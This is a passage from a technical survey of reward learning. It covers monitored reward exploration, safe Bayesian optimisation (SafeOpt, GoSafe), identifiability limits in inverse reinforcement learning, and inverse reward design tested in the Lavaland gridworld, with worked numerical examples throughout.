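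The second step replaces R̄_E and its bonus with r_min wherever N(s_E, a_E) is zero, so the learner no longer pursues hidden rewards forever. However, this gives a reward that is merely hard to observe the same low value as one that is impossible to observe, so the learner may give up on it too early.

The third step therefore adds separate "observe" episodes, in which the learner ignores the task and plans to maximise

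R̃_obs = [1 − exp(−c / N(s, a))] · 1{N(s_E, a_E) = 0} + β_obs / √N(s, a)

The factor 1{…} equals one if the environment's reward has never appeared for that state and action, and zero otherwise. The bracketed term is an upper confidence limit on the probability that the reward will appear on the next try, after N tries without success. With c = 3, this limit is 0.95 after one failed try, 0.26 after ten and 0.03 after a hundred. Failed tries now reduce the incentive to return, unlike under ordinary optimism.

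The program runs an observe episode whenever it has run fewer than about log k of them in k episodes, which is about seven in the first thousand with natural logarithms. In the remaining "optimise" episodes, it follows the best policy under the pessimistic rewards. In the three-path example, the observe episodes keep checking the left-hand path, but less and less often, while the optimise episodes settle on the gold.

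Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's value in M↓ is within ε of the best possible on all but

Õ(|S| |A| H / (ε³ (1 − γ)⁵ ρ))

steps. Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of combined states and actions, H is the length of the longest episode, and ρ is the smallest non-zero probability of observing a reward. The Õ hides constants and logarithms. A reward that appears one time in twenty makes the bound twenty times as large as one that always appears, and a matching result for one-step problems shows that this dependence on 1/ρ is essentially unavoidable. The bound is no guide to actual running times, since (1 − γ)⁻⁵ is ten billion at γ = 0.99. The experiments also used bonuses tuned by hand for each environment instead of those in the theorem.

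Monitored MBIE-EB did better than Directed-E² on 43 of 48 benchmarks and about equally well on the other five. The most informative test is the larger grid, called Bottleneck, where some cells have a reward of −10 that is never shown, even with the monitor on. Monitored MBIE-EB learned to avoid these cells and reach the chest, even when the monitor showed the other rewards only 5% of the time. It needed 30% fewer steps when it knew in advance how this monitor worked. Directed-E² kept walking through the −10 cells because it never corrected its random initial estimates.

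That comparison slightly favours pessimism. The hidden cells were as bad as possible, so the worst-case assumption was correct, and the test could not measure how much reward a pessimistic agent misses when a hidden outcome is good. Kazemipour and colleagues also note that Directed-E² would eventually find the minimax-optimal policy if it started with pessimistic estimates, so its failure is partly due to its starting values.

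### Guessing hidden rewards with a neural network

Monitored MBIE-EB counts visits, which is impossible in a large problem. Mohammedalamen and Bowling study a robot that waters eight plants in a ten-by-ten room, a task with more than 10²¹ states. In work first released in May 2025, they train a neural network to predict rewards from the monitored steps and use its predictions for all other steps.

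In one test, the monitor covered only the left half of the room. This makes the problem formally unsolvable, because no observation can rule out that watering plants on the right is harmful. A minimax-optimal robot would have no reason to water there. The robot with the reward network watered plants well in both halves, and the network's squared error was almost the same in each (a ratio of 1.004). This is consistent with the theory, because the robot's success on the right depended on the plants there being like those on the left, which happened to be true but which no data could have confirmed.

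The assumption failed when Mohammedalamen and Bowling added cacti, which the robot should not water, to the unmonitored half only. The robot watered them about as often as the ordinary plants, even though its input marked them as different. The network's error was more than two billion times as large on unmonitored steps as on monitored ones. The ratio is that large mostly because the monitored error was tiny, since with rewards between −1 and 1 a squared error can hardly exceed 4. Still, an engineer who checked the network only where rewards were visible would have found it almost perfect.

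Their remedy is to train 500 reward networks from different random starting points. At each update, a "k-of-N" method samples N of them and improves the policy's average performance under the k networks that give it the lowest reward. They tested this in a room where the monitored half contained plants and cacti and the unmonitored half also contained unfamiliar plants. With a single reward network, the robot watered one unfamiliar type about four times per episode, although this average was very uncertain (0.8 to 8). The 1-of-10 policy reduced that by about 80% and watered the ordinary plants somewhat more often. The method depends on the networks assigning different rewards to unfamiliar things, but networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake.

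### Keeping every trial safe

Monitored MBIE-EB is pessimistic only in its optimise episodes. In an observe episode, the learner seeks out outcomes it has never seen, including any that are worth −10. This is harmless in a simulated grid but unacceptable when the trial is a medical treatment. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, study a simpler problem with no states or hidden rewards. The learner repeatedly picks a setting x and sees a noisy measurement of its score f(x), but every setting it tries must have a score of at least h.

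Their algorithm, SafeOpt, fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every setting a predicted score μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x), which is small near settings it has already tried. From these it computes a confidence interval, μ(x) ± √β σ(x), with lower end ℓ(x) and upper end u(x). SafeOpt also assumes that the score changes by at most L per unit of distance d. It certifies a new setting x′ as safe if some setting x that is already certified satisfies

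ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

Some certified settings could still be the best, because their upper bound u(x) is at least as high as every certified setting's lower bound ℓ. Others could enlarge the safe set if their score turned out to be as high as u(x). SafeOpt tries the setting from either group with the widest interval.

Suppose a nerve stimulator has eight levels, the patient's rating must not fall below 4 out of 10, and the ratings of neighbouring levels differ by at most 2 points. The true ratings for levels 1 to 8, which are hidden from the program, are 7, 8, 7, 5, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Each trial determines the rating of the level tried to within 0.4 points. To keep the arithmetic simple, the intervals for untried levels come only from the 2-point limit. The doctors know only that level 1 is safe.

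| Trial | Level tried | Interval afterwards | Newly certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6.6 to 7.4 | Level 2 (6.6 − 2 = 4.6) |
| 2 | 2 | 7.6 to 8.4 | Level 3 (7.6 − 2 = 5.6) |
| 3 | 3 | 6.6 to 7.4 | Level 4 (6.6 − 2 = 4.6) |
| 4 | 4 | 4.6 to 5.4 | None (4.6 − 2 = 2.6) |

Further trials at level 4 can't certify level 5, since even the top of level 4's interval gives only 5.4 − 2 = 3.4. The program therefore settles on level 2, with a rating of 8. Levels 6, 7 and 8 are all safe, and level 8 has a rating of 9, but the program never tries them.

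A different order of trials would not have helped. If one level certifies another, it also certifies every level in between, because those are closer to it. Level 5 is unsafe, so no lower level can certify anything beyond it. A different patient could have the same ratings on levels 1 to 4 and a rating of 1 on level 8, and the program would collect the same data. Sui and colleagues therefore compare SafeOpt only with the best setting that it can reach by safe steps from its starting point. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe and the program comes within ε of that setting after a finite number of trials.

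The proof requires very wide intervals. It uses β = 2B + 300 γₜ log³(t/δ), where B limits the complexity of the score function and γₜ (unrelated to the discount factor) measures how much t trials can reveal. Even if γₜ were 1, β would be about 132,000 at the hundredth trial with δ = 0.05, and the interval would extend 363 standard deviations each way. With intervals that wide, the program would hardly ever certify anything new. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) sets β to 3 in its experiments and reports that this is safe in practice, though the proof does not guarantee it.

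SafeOpt did well in its original tests. Sui and colleagues had it recommend films to people whose ratings were already on record, with the average rating as the safety threshold. For one user who had given *Return of the Jedi* the highest rating, SafeOpt's first four recommendations all scored above the threshold, while a standard optimiser's fourth recommendation, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, fell below it. Over the whole dataset, SafeOpt very rarely made an unsafe recommendation. It also performed well on recorded responses to electrical stimulation in rats with spinal injuries, where the standard optimiser soon violated the safety threshold.

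### Reaching regions cut off from the start

Several later methods use their trials more efficiently. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) first enlarges the safe set, then searches inside it. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* found that both this method and SafeOpt waste trials on parts of the boundary irrelevant to the objective, especially in two dimensions, where there is more boundary to test. Its method learns about safety only where the search for a better score requires it. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) chooses each trial for what it would reveal about safety or the location of the best score.

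These improvements do not close the gap at level 5, and neither does most recent work. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) handles different kinds of measurement noise but still guarantees finding only the best reachable setting. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) derives new confidence bounds, and *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) also maintains a growing safe set. Both need at least one safe setting to start. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which concerns mobile networks, warns that a poor starting set combined with cautious exploration can leave the search stuck near its starting point.

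*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) lets a robot reach safe settings that lie beyond unsafe ones by monitoring each trial as it runs. It first explores settings near the start, as SafeOpt does. It then learns which physical states of the robot, such as positions and speeds, a known safe setting can recover from. Finally, it tries settings anywhere, even ones that may be unsafe, and switches to the safe setting if the robot reaches the edge of the recoverable states. Baumann and colleagues prove that, under suitable assumptions, this method finds the best safe setting overall with high probability. They tested it on a real pendulum mounted on a rotating arm.

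GoSafe works only if danger builds up visibly and the backup acts in time. Doctors could try level 8 on the stimulator if discomfort rose slowly enough for them to return to level 2. They couldn't do this with an injected drug, because they can't take back the dose.

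## Inferring the reward from demonstrations and comparisons, and what the data leave open

SafeOpt and the plant-watering robot could measure the reward on at least some trials. When no trial can measure it, engineers have to infer it from what people do or prefer, which requires a formula for how people's choices depend on their reward. Even with the right formula, many rewards usually fit the data equally well, however much data there is. This partial identifiability is often harmless if the aim is to find the best policy in the same environment, but it can matter a good deal if a limit rules that policy out or the environment changes.

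### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Suppose a commuter takes the train on three days and the bus on one. If engineers assume that people always act optimally, a reward of zero everywhere fits these trips, as Ng and Russell pointed out, because every choice is then optimal. Early algorithms looked instead for the reward under which the observed policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning has mostly replaced them, as Armstrong and Mindermann note in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). It assumes that people are noisily rational, so they choose better courses of action more often but not always:

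P(ξ | R) = exp(β G(ξ)) / Σ_ξ′ exp(β G(ξ′))

Here ξ is a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, and G(ξ) is its discounted sum of rewards. The number β measures how consistently the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choices are random, and as β grows they become optimal.

The program searches for the reward that makes the demonstrated trajectories most probable. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as travel time and price, the program compares each feature's average in the demonstrations with the average it predicts from its current reward. It raises the weight of any feature whose average is higher in the demonstrations than predicted, and the two averages are equal at the best fit.

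When actions have uncertain results, this formula treats good luck as something the person chose. The causal-entropy version avoids the mistake by giving probabilities to actions instead:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(β Q(s, a′))

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + (γ/β) log Σ_a′ exp(β Q(s′, a′))]

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a and then continuing in the same noisy way, and E averages over the possible next states s′. The logarithm is a softened maximum over the next actions. The reward here can also depend on the next state, which is important.

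The Bayesian version gives each candidate reward a prior probability P(R) and updates it:

P(R | data) ∝ P(R) Πᵢ [exp(β A*(sᵢ, aᵢ)) / Σₐ exp(β A*(sᵢ, a))]

A* is the advantage of an action when all later actions are optimal, so it is zero for the best action and negative for the rest. A person who chooses by this formula is called Boltzmann-rational.

In the commuter example, suppose three candidate rewards start out equally likely: the train is better by 1, the bus is better by 1, or there is no difference. With β = 1, the first candidate predicts the train on 73% of days, the second on 27% and the third on half. After three train trips and one bus trip, the candidates' probabilities are about 58%, 8% and 34%. After thirty train trips and ten bus trips, the first candidate's probability is over 99%. The third candidate, the zero reward, no longer fits every set of choices, because it now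 predicts an even chance of train or bus each day, which the data can contradict.

### Inferring a reward from comparisons

Christiano and colleagues' method for comparing video clips uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. The probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(G(A)) / [exp(G(A)) + exp(G(B))] = σ(G(A) − G(B))

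where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and G is now the sum of the rewards that a neural network predicts for a clip. Training minimises the loss

−Σ log σ(G(preferred clip) − G(other clip))

over all the comparisons. Each step raises the predicted reward of the preferred clip and lowers that of the other, by more when the network had expected the opposite answer.

If people prefer A in 75 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting difference in reward is log(0.75/0.25) = log 3, or about 1.10. The loss is 69.3 if the network gives both clips the same reward, and falls to its minimum of 56.2 at a difference of 1.10. If people prefer A in 90 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting difference is 2.20. If all 100 answers favour A, there is no minimum, because a larger difference always reduces the loss. The size of the difference then depends on when the engineers stop training, or on any penalty they put on large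 rewards.

The same 75% could come from one hesitant rater or from a hundred raters with strong preferences, a quarter of whom prefer B. The model gives a difference of 1.10 in both cases, although an engineer might want to treat them differently.

Assuming β = 1 in the formula also fixes the scale of the reward. If the raters' true β is 2, the true difference is only 0.55. With a cost threshold, doubling every reward doesn't change the best policy within the limit, because the solver finds a multiplier twice as large. But if the engineers fixed the multiplier in advance, doubling the reward halves the relative weight of the cost.

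Comparisons between clips of equal length also cannot reveal whether a constant has been added to the reward for every step, because it changes both clips' totals by the same amount. In a game that ends when the player dies, however, a large positive constant makes it best to stay alive as long as possible, and a large negative one makes it best to die quickly.

### When the data are enough

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test for whether such gaps matter. They treat a source of data as a function f that turns a reward into what the learner would observe with unlimited data. Rewards that produce the same observations form a class, and the learner can't tell them apart. A use of the reward, such as computing the best policy, is a function g, which groups rewards by the result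 they lead to. The data are sufficient for the use if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for every pair of rewards. In other words, every class of the source must lie inside a class of the use.

Suppose the commuter can also cycle, and always takes the train. Rewards of 3 for the train, 2 for the bus and 1 for cycling fit this behaviour, and so do rewards of 3, 1 and 2. If all three options are available, the data are sufficient to choose the best one, because the train has the highest reward in both cases. If a spending limit rules out the train, the best option is the bus under the first set of rewards but cycling under the second, so the data are no longer sufficient. An engineer who plans to add constraints therefore needs to know how the inferior policies rank.

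A less consistent commuter would reveal more about their rewards. If someone who is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 takes the train on 70% of days, the bus on 20% and the bicycle on 10%, the reward for the bus must exceed the reward for the bicycle by log 2, or about 0.69.

### Changes to the reward that the data can't detect

Skalse and colleagues describe each class by the changes one can make to a reward without leaving it. The best-known change is potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and sets

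R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ is zero in states where the task ends, so the added terms along any trajectory cancel in pairs, leaving only −Φ of the first state. This shifts the return of every policy that starts there by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged.

For example, a walker can go straight to the finish for a reward of 1, or stop at a café for 0 and then go on to the finish for 2. With γ = 0.9, the café route is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If Φ(café) = 100 and Φ = 0 elsewhere, the reward becomes 90 for walking to the café and −98 for walking on from it, but the route is still worth 90 − 0.9 × 98 = 1.8.

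Redistribution over next states changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes while keeping their average the same. A fair coin toss with rewards of 2 for heads and 0 for tails has the same average reward as one with 0 for heads and 2 for tails. A noisily rational person who can't influence the coin behaves the same way in both cases. Outcomes that can never happen may have any reward.

A monotonic change keeps the order of the rewards but can change the distances between them. Skalse and colleagues use the version that also leaves zero at zero. Someone who compares outcomes without error gives the same answers whether their rewards are 0, 2 and 3 or 0, 2 and 10. But a certain 2 is better than an even chance of 0 or 3, and worse than an even chance of 0 or 10. This change can therefore alter which policy is best, unlike shaping and redistribution.

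With unlimited data and a correct model of the person, the main sources compare as follows:

| Data | What remains undetermined | Best policy in the same environment? | Ranking of all policies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour, showing every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes | No |
| Boltzmann-rational or causal-entropy behaviour | Potential shaping and redistribution | Yes | Yes |
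| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with equal Φ at all starting states; rewards on unreachable steps | Yes | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Rewards on impossible steps | Yes | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | In some problems, any monotonic change that keeps zero at zero | Not always | Not always |

Noisy comparisons reveal more than perfect ones because raters make more mistakes when two options are close in reward, so the error rate measures the difference. This works only if the errors follow the assumed formula and each pair is compared often enough to estimate its error rate. The result for fragments is also stronger than any real set of clips supports, since it relies on comparing single steps with each other and with no step at all.

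Two data sources that leave different aspects of the reward ambiguous determine more about it together than either does alone. But Skalse and colleagues warn that most sources leave similar ambiguities in a single environment, and suggest collecting data from several environments.

### When the environment changes

The walker's two rewards are equivalent only at γ = 0.9. If the discount factor rises to 0.91, the café route is worth 1.82 under the original reward. Under the shaped reward it is worth 90 − 0.91 × 98 = 0.82, less than the 1 for going straight to the finish. An engineer who had learned the shaped reward would therefore send the walker straight to the finish, even though the café route is better under the original reward. The example follows one in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024).

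They also give an example in which the ground changes. On a slippery grid, an agent that tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work similarly. One reward function gives +1 for any movement with a rightward part and −1 for any with a leftward part. Another gives −1 for moving straight right, +2 for each rightward diagonal, and the opposite values on the left. Trying to go right earns 1 on average under both, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1, so the two rewards produce identical behaviour. On dry ground, where the agent goes exactly where it intends, the first makes it go right and the second makes it go left.

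Skalse and Abate prove that, for the standard models of behaviour, any change in the dynamics, however small, has this effect. The rewards that fit the old data include some that are as far apart as possible in the new environment, on a scale that compares how rewards rank policies. The theorem concerns the worst pair of fitting rewards, which can look strange. In the walker example, a program that considered only rewards between −10 and 10 could not go wrong when the discount factor changed by 0.01, but this would be because of the assumed range and not the data.

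If the reward depends only on the state and action, redistribution disappears as a source of ambiguity. Shaping still causes trouble, because the average of Φ(s′) depends on the dynamics, but demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different environments can then pin down the reward. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study which environments to choose when each demonstration is expensive. Their program first cycles through all the available environments. It then repeatedly asks for a demonstration in the one where the expert's behaviour depends most on parts of the reward that are still uncertain. They prove that, after enough demonstrations, the resulting policy's shortfall in a new environment is at most about

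d⋆ d_U / N + g B²

ignoring constants and logarithms. N is the number of demonstrations, d_U counts the independent parts of the reward that the available environments can reveal, and d⋆ is a related measure that allows for noise. B limits the size of the reward's weights. The last term doesn't shrink with more data, because g measures how much the new environment depends on parts of the reward that none of the old ones reveal.

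In one experiment, Villin and colleagues collected 100 demonstrations from a varied set of ten small random environments and tested the results in 1,000 new ones. A reward learned in a single environment gave a worst shortfall of 0.244. Copying the expert's actions did better, at 0.200, even though the usual argument for learning a reward is that it transfers better than a copied policy. Cycling through all ten environments gave 0.196, and choosing them actively from the start gave 0.126.

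On a set of random mazes, the active program also needed only 20 demonstrations to do as well as cycling did with 100. It often chose mazes with no route to any goal. An expert who wanders evenly around such a maze reveals that the reward is the same everywhere the expert can reach. Villin and colleagues tested only small problems that a computer can solve exactly, with an expert who followed the assumed formula.

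### When the model of the person is wrong

Real people don't follow these formulas exactly, so Skalse and Abate work out which departures from each formula still allow a correct inference. If a program assumes Boltzmann-rational behaviour but has the wrong β, it infers the true reward multiplied by a constant, so it still ranks policies correctly. It also finds the right optimal policy from someone who isn't Boltzmann-rational, provided that the person takes every action at least occasionally and the best ones most often. If the program assumes perfectly optimal behaviour, any departure can make its inference wrong. A wrong discount factor or a wrong belief about the dynamics can make the inference wrong under any of the standard models, as the café and the slippery grid illustrate.

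The discount factor is a serious case, because people don't seem to have a constant one. Many would take £100 today over £110 tomorrow, but £110 in 31 days over £100 in 30. Psychologists call this hyperbolic discounting. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that such people's behaviour generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the correct optimal policy. A better model of discounting would not supply the missing information.

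The size of the errors depends on how they are measured. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. Villin and colleagues report that their guarantees still hold when the expert departs from the assumed formula, with an added error proportional to how suboptimal the expert is. These findings are compatible. If a commuter takes the train on 50.1% of days and a slight error in the model makes this look like 49.9%, the inferred preference reverses. A measure that ignores the size of rewards counts this as a complete error, but acting on the reversed preference loses the commuter almost no reward. Villin and colleagues measure that loss, and they also assume that the program knows the dynamics and a bound on the reward.

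Other recent work separates errors that data can correct from errors that it can't. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) infers rewards from a demonstrator who is still learning which option is best. In one experiment, with four options and 2,000 rounds, it gives the program a wrong idea of how uncertain the demonstrator was at the start. The resulting errors were largest early on and generally shrank as the demonstrator's experience outweighed the starting beliefs. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes models that are too simple to represent a person's policy from a wrong theory of how the person decides. A larger network can fix the first problem, but if the theory is wrong, the fitted reward is still well defined and may not be the person's own.

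*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) replaces the formula with a model trained to predict rewards directly from behaviour, including behaviour that is far from optimal. This still assumes that the training examples resemble the people the system will meet later. As *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* points out, recorded behaviour is far more plentiful than ratings, which makes inverse reinforcement learning attractive, but this data is of little use if a roughly correct model of people leads to a badly wrong reward.

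### Values or mistakes?

Every evening a woman sets her alarm for six the next morning, and every morning she turns it off and goes back to sleep. She may want to get up but lack the willpower, or she may want to sleep and set the alarm out of habit. Watching her for another year, or in other bedrooms, would not show which explanation is right.

Armstrong and Mindermann put this in general terms. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns rewards into policies and includes all the person's biases. An observer who knows the policy π perfectly can only conclude that p(R) = π. Any reward satisfies this equation with a suitable planner, and the following pairs always do:

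- a planner that produces π whatever the reward, with a reward of zero;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward.

Behaviour alone also cannot distinguish the true reward R from −R. If p is the real planner, a planner that reverses the sign of its reward and then applies p will produce the same behaviour from −R. A system that inferred −R would work towards the opposite of what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann add that if no reward can be ruled out, then for every policy there is some reward under which the policy's loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

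When theories fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair that fits can generate π with one extra instruction, so no such pair can be much simpler than π itself. The three pairs in the list take only a few instructions to build from π, so they are close to the minimum. The mirror image needs only two extra minus signs, so simplicity can't distinguish a reward from its opposite either.

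Both conclusions assume a programming language in which these operations are short, which seems reasonable. The claim that the true pair is much more complicated than the degenerate ones is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by noting that a realistic planner has to specify the exact strength of every bias, such as how much more an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate than for wine.

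Inference can still work despite this result, because engineers can assume more than simplicity. Skalse and Abate's result on Boltzmann-rational models needs only the assumption that people take the best actions most often. That assumption excludes the mirror image and the planner that ignores rewards, and it is enough to find the optimal policy in a fixed environment. But it gives the wrong answer for the woman with the alarm if she really wants to get up, since she makes the same mistake every morning. A demonstrator who obeys a limit can also mislead the program by avoiding the action with the highest reward.

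Different kinds of data can help. An engineer could ask the woman in the evening whether she wants to get up at six. But her answer is also behaviour, and trusting it over what she does in the morning is a judgement about which reflects her values. Armstrong and Mindermann call such judgements normative assumptions and argue that observation alone can't supply them. They also cite evidence that people's statements about their values vary with the order of the questions. Still, people often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so they must share some of these assumptions, even if nobody has managed to write them down.

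Training on comparisons also relies on a normative assumption. The Bradley–Terry model treats the answer that raters choose more often as the better one, so if most raters make the same mistake, the reward model learns it as a preference.

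## Treating the written reward as evidence about the intended one

Writing a reward function is a form of behaviour, so a program can learn from it what the writer wants, just as it can learn a commuter's preferences from their choice of train. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this inverse reward design. A reward that passed its tests is good evidence of what its writer wants in the test environments, but weak evidence about anything those environments lacked, such as the lava that the engineer Alice forgot about in their example.

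### From one written reward to many possible intentions

Suppose the reward for a trajectory ξ is a weighted sum of its features, w·φ(ξ), where φ might count steps, grass cells and lava cells. Alice has true weights w* in mind but writes proxy weights w̃ for a training environment M̃. The model of her choice is

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β E[w*·φ(ξ)])

where E averages over the trajectories of a robot that optimises w̃ in M̃. Alice is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to behaviour that she would rate highly, and β measures how reliably she finds a good one. Her numbers matter only through the behaviour they produce. If φ̃ stands for the average features of that behaviour, Bayes' rule gives

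P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z̃(w)

The normalising constant Z̃(w) adds up the same exponential for every proxy that Alice could have written.

Suppose a training map has two routes to the target, six steps on dirt or four steps across grass. Each step has a reward of −1, and the extra penalty for a grass cell is 0, 1 or 4, with equal prior probability. Alice's proxy sends the robot along the dirt. With β = 1, the exponential is e⁻⁶ for all three penalties, because the dirt route has no grass in it. The normalising constant differs between them because it also includes the grass route. If half of all possible proxies lead to each route, the probability that Alice chooses one leading to the dirt route is 12% for a penalty of 0, 88% for a penalty of 1, and almost 100% for a penalty of 4. The posterior probabilities of the three penalties are therefore about 6%, 44% and 50%. The robot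 can infer that grass probably has a penalty, but it has little evidence about whether that penalty is 1 or 4.

In a realistic problem, Z̃(w) is very hard to compute. There are infinitely many proxies, and finding the behaviour that each one produces means solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One adds up the exponentials for a limited sample of proxies, always including the candidate w itself. The other replaces the sum over proxies with one over trajectories:

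Z(w) = (∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ)^β

This amounts to maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The robot works out what it would do in the training environment under Alice's proxy, then treats that behaviour as β demonstrations by Alice. In the two-route example with β = 1, this method gives the same posterior as before.

### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid called Lavaland. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, while 5% of the test map is lava. No behaviour in training touches lava, so the lava feature is zero in φ̃ and in every term of Z̃. The lava weight therefore doesn't affect the likelihood, and its posterior equals its prior (provided the prior treats it as independent of the other weights). The robot disregards the lava weight in Alice's proxy, because any other value would have led to the same behaviour in training.

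Suppose the lava weight is equally likely to be −3, 0 or +3. The robot can reach the target in four steps, two of them on lava, or walk around in eight steps:

| Lava weight | Return through lava | Return going around |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −10 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| +3 | 2 | −8 |

If Alice's proxy gives lava a weight of zero, a robot that takes the proxy literally will cross the lava, while one that plans for the worst of the three weights will go around it.

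The experiments measured how often a robot entered lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, including lava. Another version imitated reward hacking with two sensors that agreed throughout training. On the test map, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The cautious robot could not tell from Alice's proxy which sensor she meant to rely on, so it headed for a target that both sensors identified. In both versions, the robot entered lava in fewer runs when it used inverse reward design with cautious planning.

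Two harder versions had no lava feature. The robot instead received 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. In one version, Alice fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target, so its value for lava was arbitrary. The cautious robot still avoided lava roughly as well as in the simple versions, because many other linear rewards suited the known terrains while penalising lava. In the other version, Alice trained a classifier to label every cell as dirt, grass or target, and attached rewards to the labels. Every method did much worse. The classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava cell for the target, and the robot had to use a linear reward on the raw numbers to explain behaviour that was based on labels.

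These results support the inference, but the test favours caution, as the Bottleneck grid did, because the only unfamiliar terrain is harmful.

### Turning the posterior into a plan

The posterior protects the robot only if the planner uses its spread. Averaging the return over all the candidate rewards gives the same plan as using the average weights. In the lava example, the average lava weight is zero, so a robot that averages goes straight through, just like the literal robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a set of weights from the posterior and plan for the worst:

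maximise over ξ the minimum over sampled w of w·φ(ξ)

They also tried taking the minimum reward across samples separately at each step. This is more cautious, because it can combine one sample's penalty for lava with another's penalty for mud, and it proved much more robust in preliminary tests. Suppose there are ten new terrains and each has an independent one-in-three chance of a penalty in any sample. Only about one sample in 59,000 penalises all ten, whereas the step-by-step version only needs each terrain to be penalised in at least one sample.

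Worst-case planning also needs a baseline. Adding a constant to the value of every route under one reward doesn't change which route is best under that reward. Alice's proxy gives no information about such constants, yet they can change the plan:

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Reward 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Reward 2 plus 10 | 10 | 15 |

With rewards 1 and 2, the worst cases are 0 for route A and 1 for route B, so the robot takes B. Adding 10 to reward 2 changes the worst cases to 2 for A and 1 for B, so the robot takes A.

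The remedy is to subtract from each reward the value it gives to some reference behaviour. If route B is the reference, it scores 0 under both rewards, while A scores 1 and −5, so the robot takes B whether or not anyone has added 10. If A is the reference, the robot takes A. When the worst case covers the whole trajectory, the robot leaves its reference only for an alternative that is better under every sampled reward. The choice of reference therefore determines what the robot does when the sampled rewards disagree about whether an alternative is better.

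Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three baselines. An uncertain robot stays where it is if the baseline is the starting state, and tries to reproduce the training behaviour if the baseline is the average features of that behaviour. The third baseline compares each trajectory with all the others available under the same reward. The training baseline did best, which they attribute to the training and test maps being similar.

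The choice of baseline also matters in inverse reinforcement learning. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, describe a demonstrator who walks over white cells and avoids red ones. With no baseline, their most cautious robot took a shortcut through a red cell, because some plausible rewards penalised white cells too. When they measured returns relative to the demonstrator's, the robot avoided red. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) points out that such a robot can still improve on the demonstrator wherever the posterior leaves little doubt about which states are good.

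Brown and colleagues also consider it overly conservative to avoid every patch of red floor because it might be lava. They maximise

k · (average return) + (1 − k) · (average return in the worst cases)

where the worst cases are a chosen fraction of the posterior, such as the worst 5% of rewards. In the lava example, with the worst third, crossing scores −4k − 10(1 − k), so the robot crosses if k is above 1/3. A car that meets an unknown object in the road needs a low k, whereas a vacuum cleaner on an unfamiliar carpet can have a high one. The posterior can't determine k, because k expresses how much risk is acceptable.

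### Getting more evidence from the designer

Designers can also narrow the posterior by providing more information. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018), designers write a separate reward for each training environment, and a program multiplies the likelihoods of these rewards to infer a common one. In tests with 30 people on a gridworld and 60 on a simulated robot arm, this method took 51.4% less time on average than writing one reward for all the environments. It also reduced regret, the return lost compared with the best policy under the true reward, by 69.8% in new environments.

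Part of that gain came from treating rewards as evidence. In the gridworld study, applying inverse reward design to the single joint reward also lowered regret, though by less. The study is useful support because it tested people, while many tests of these methods use simulated designers. But participants were shown the trajectory they were supposed to produce, so they did not have to decide what they wanted. Separate design helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five terrains, and did about as well as joint design when each contained two or all five.

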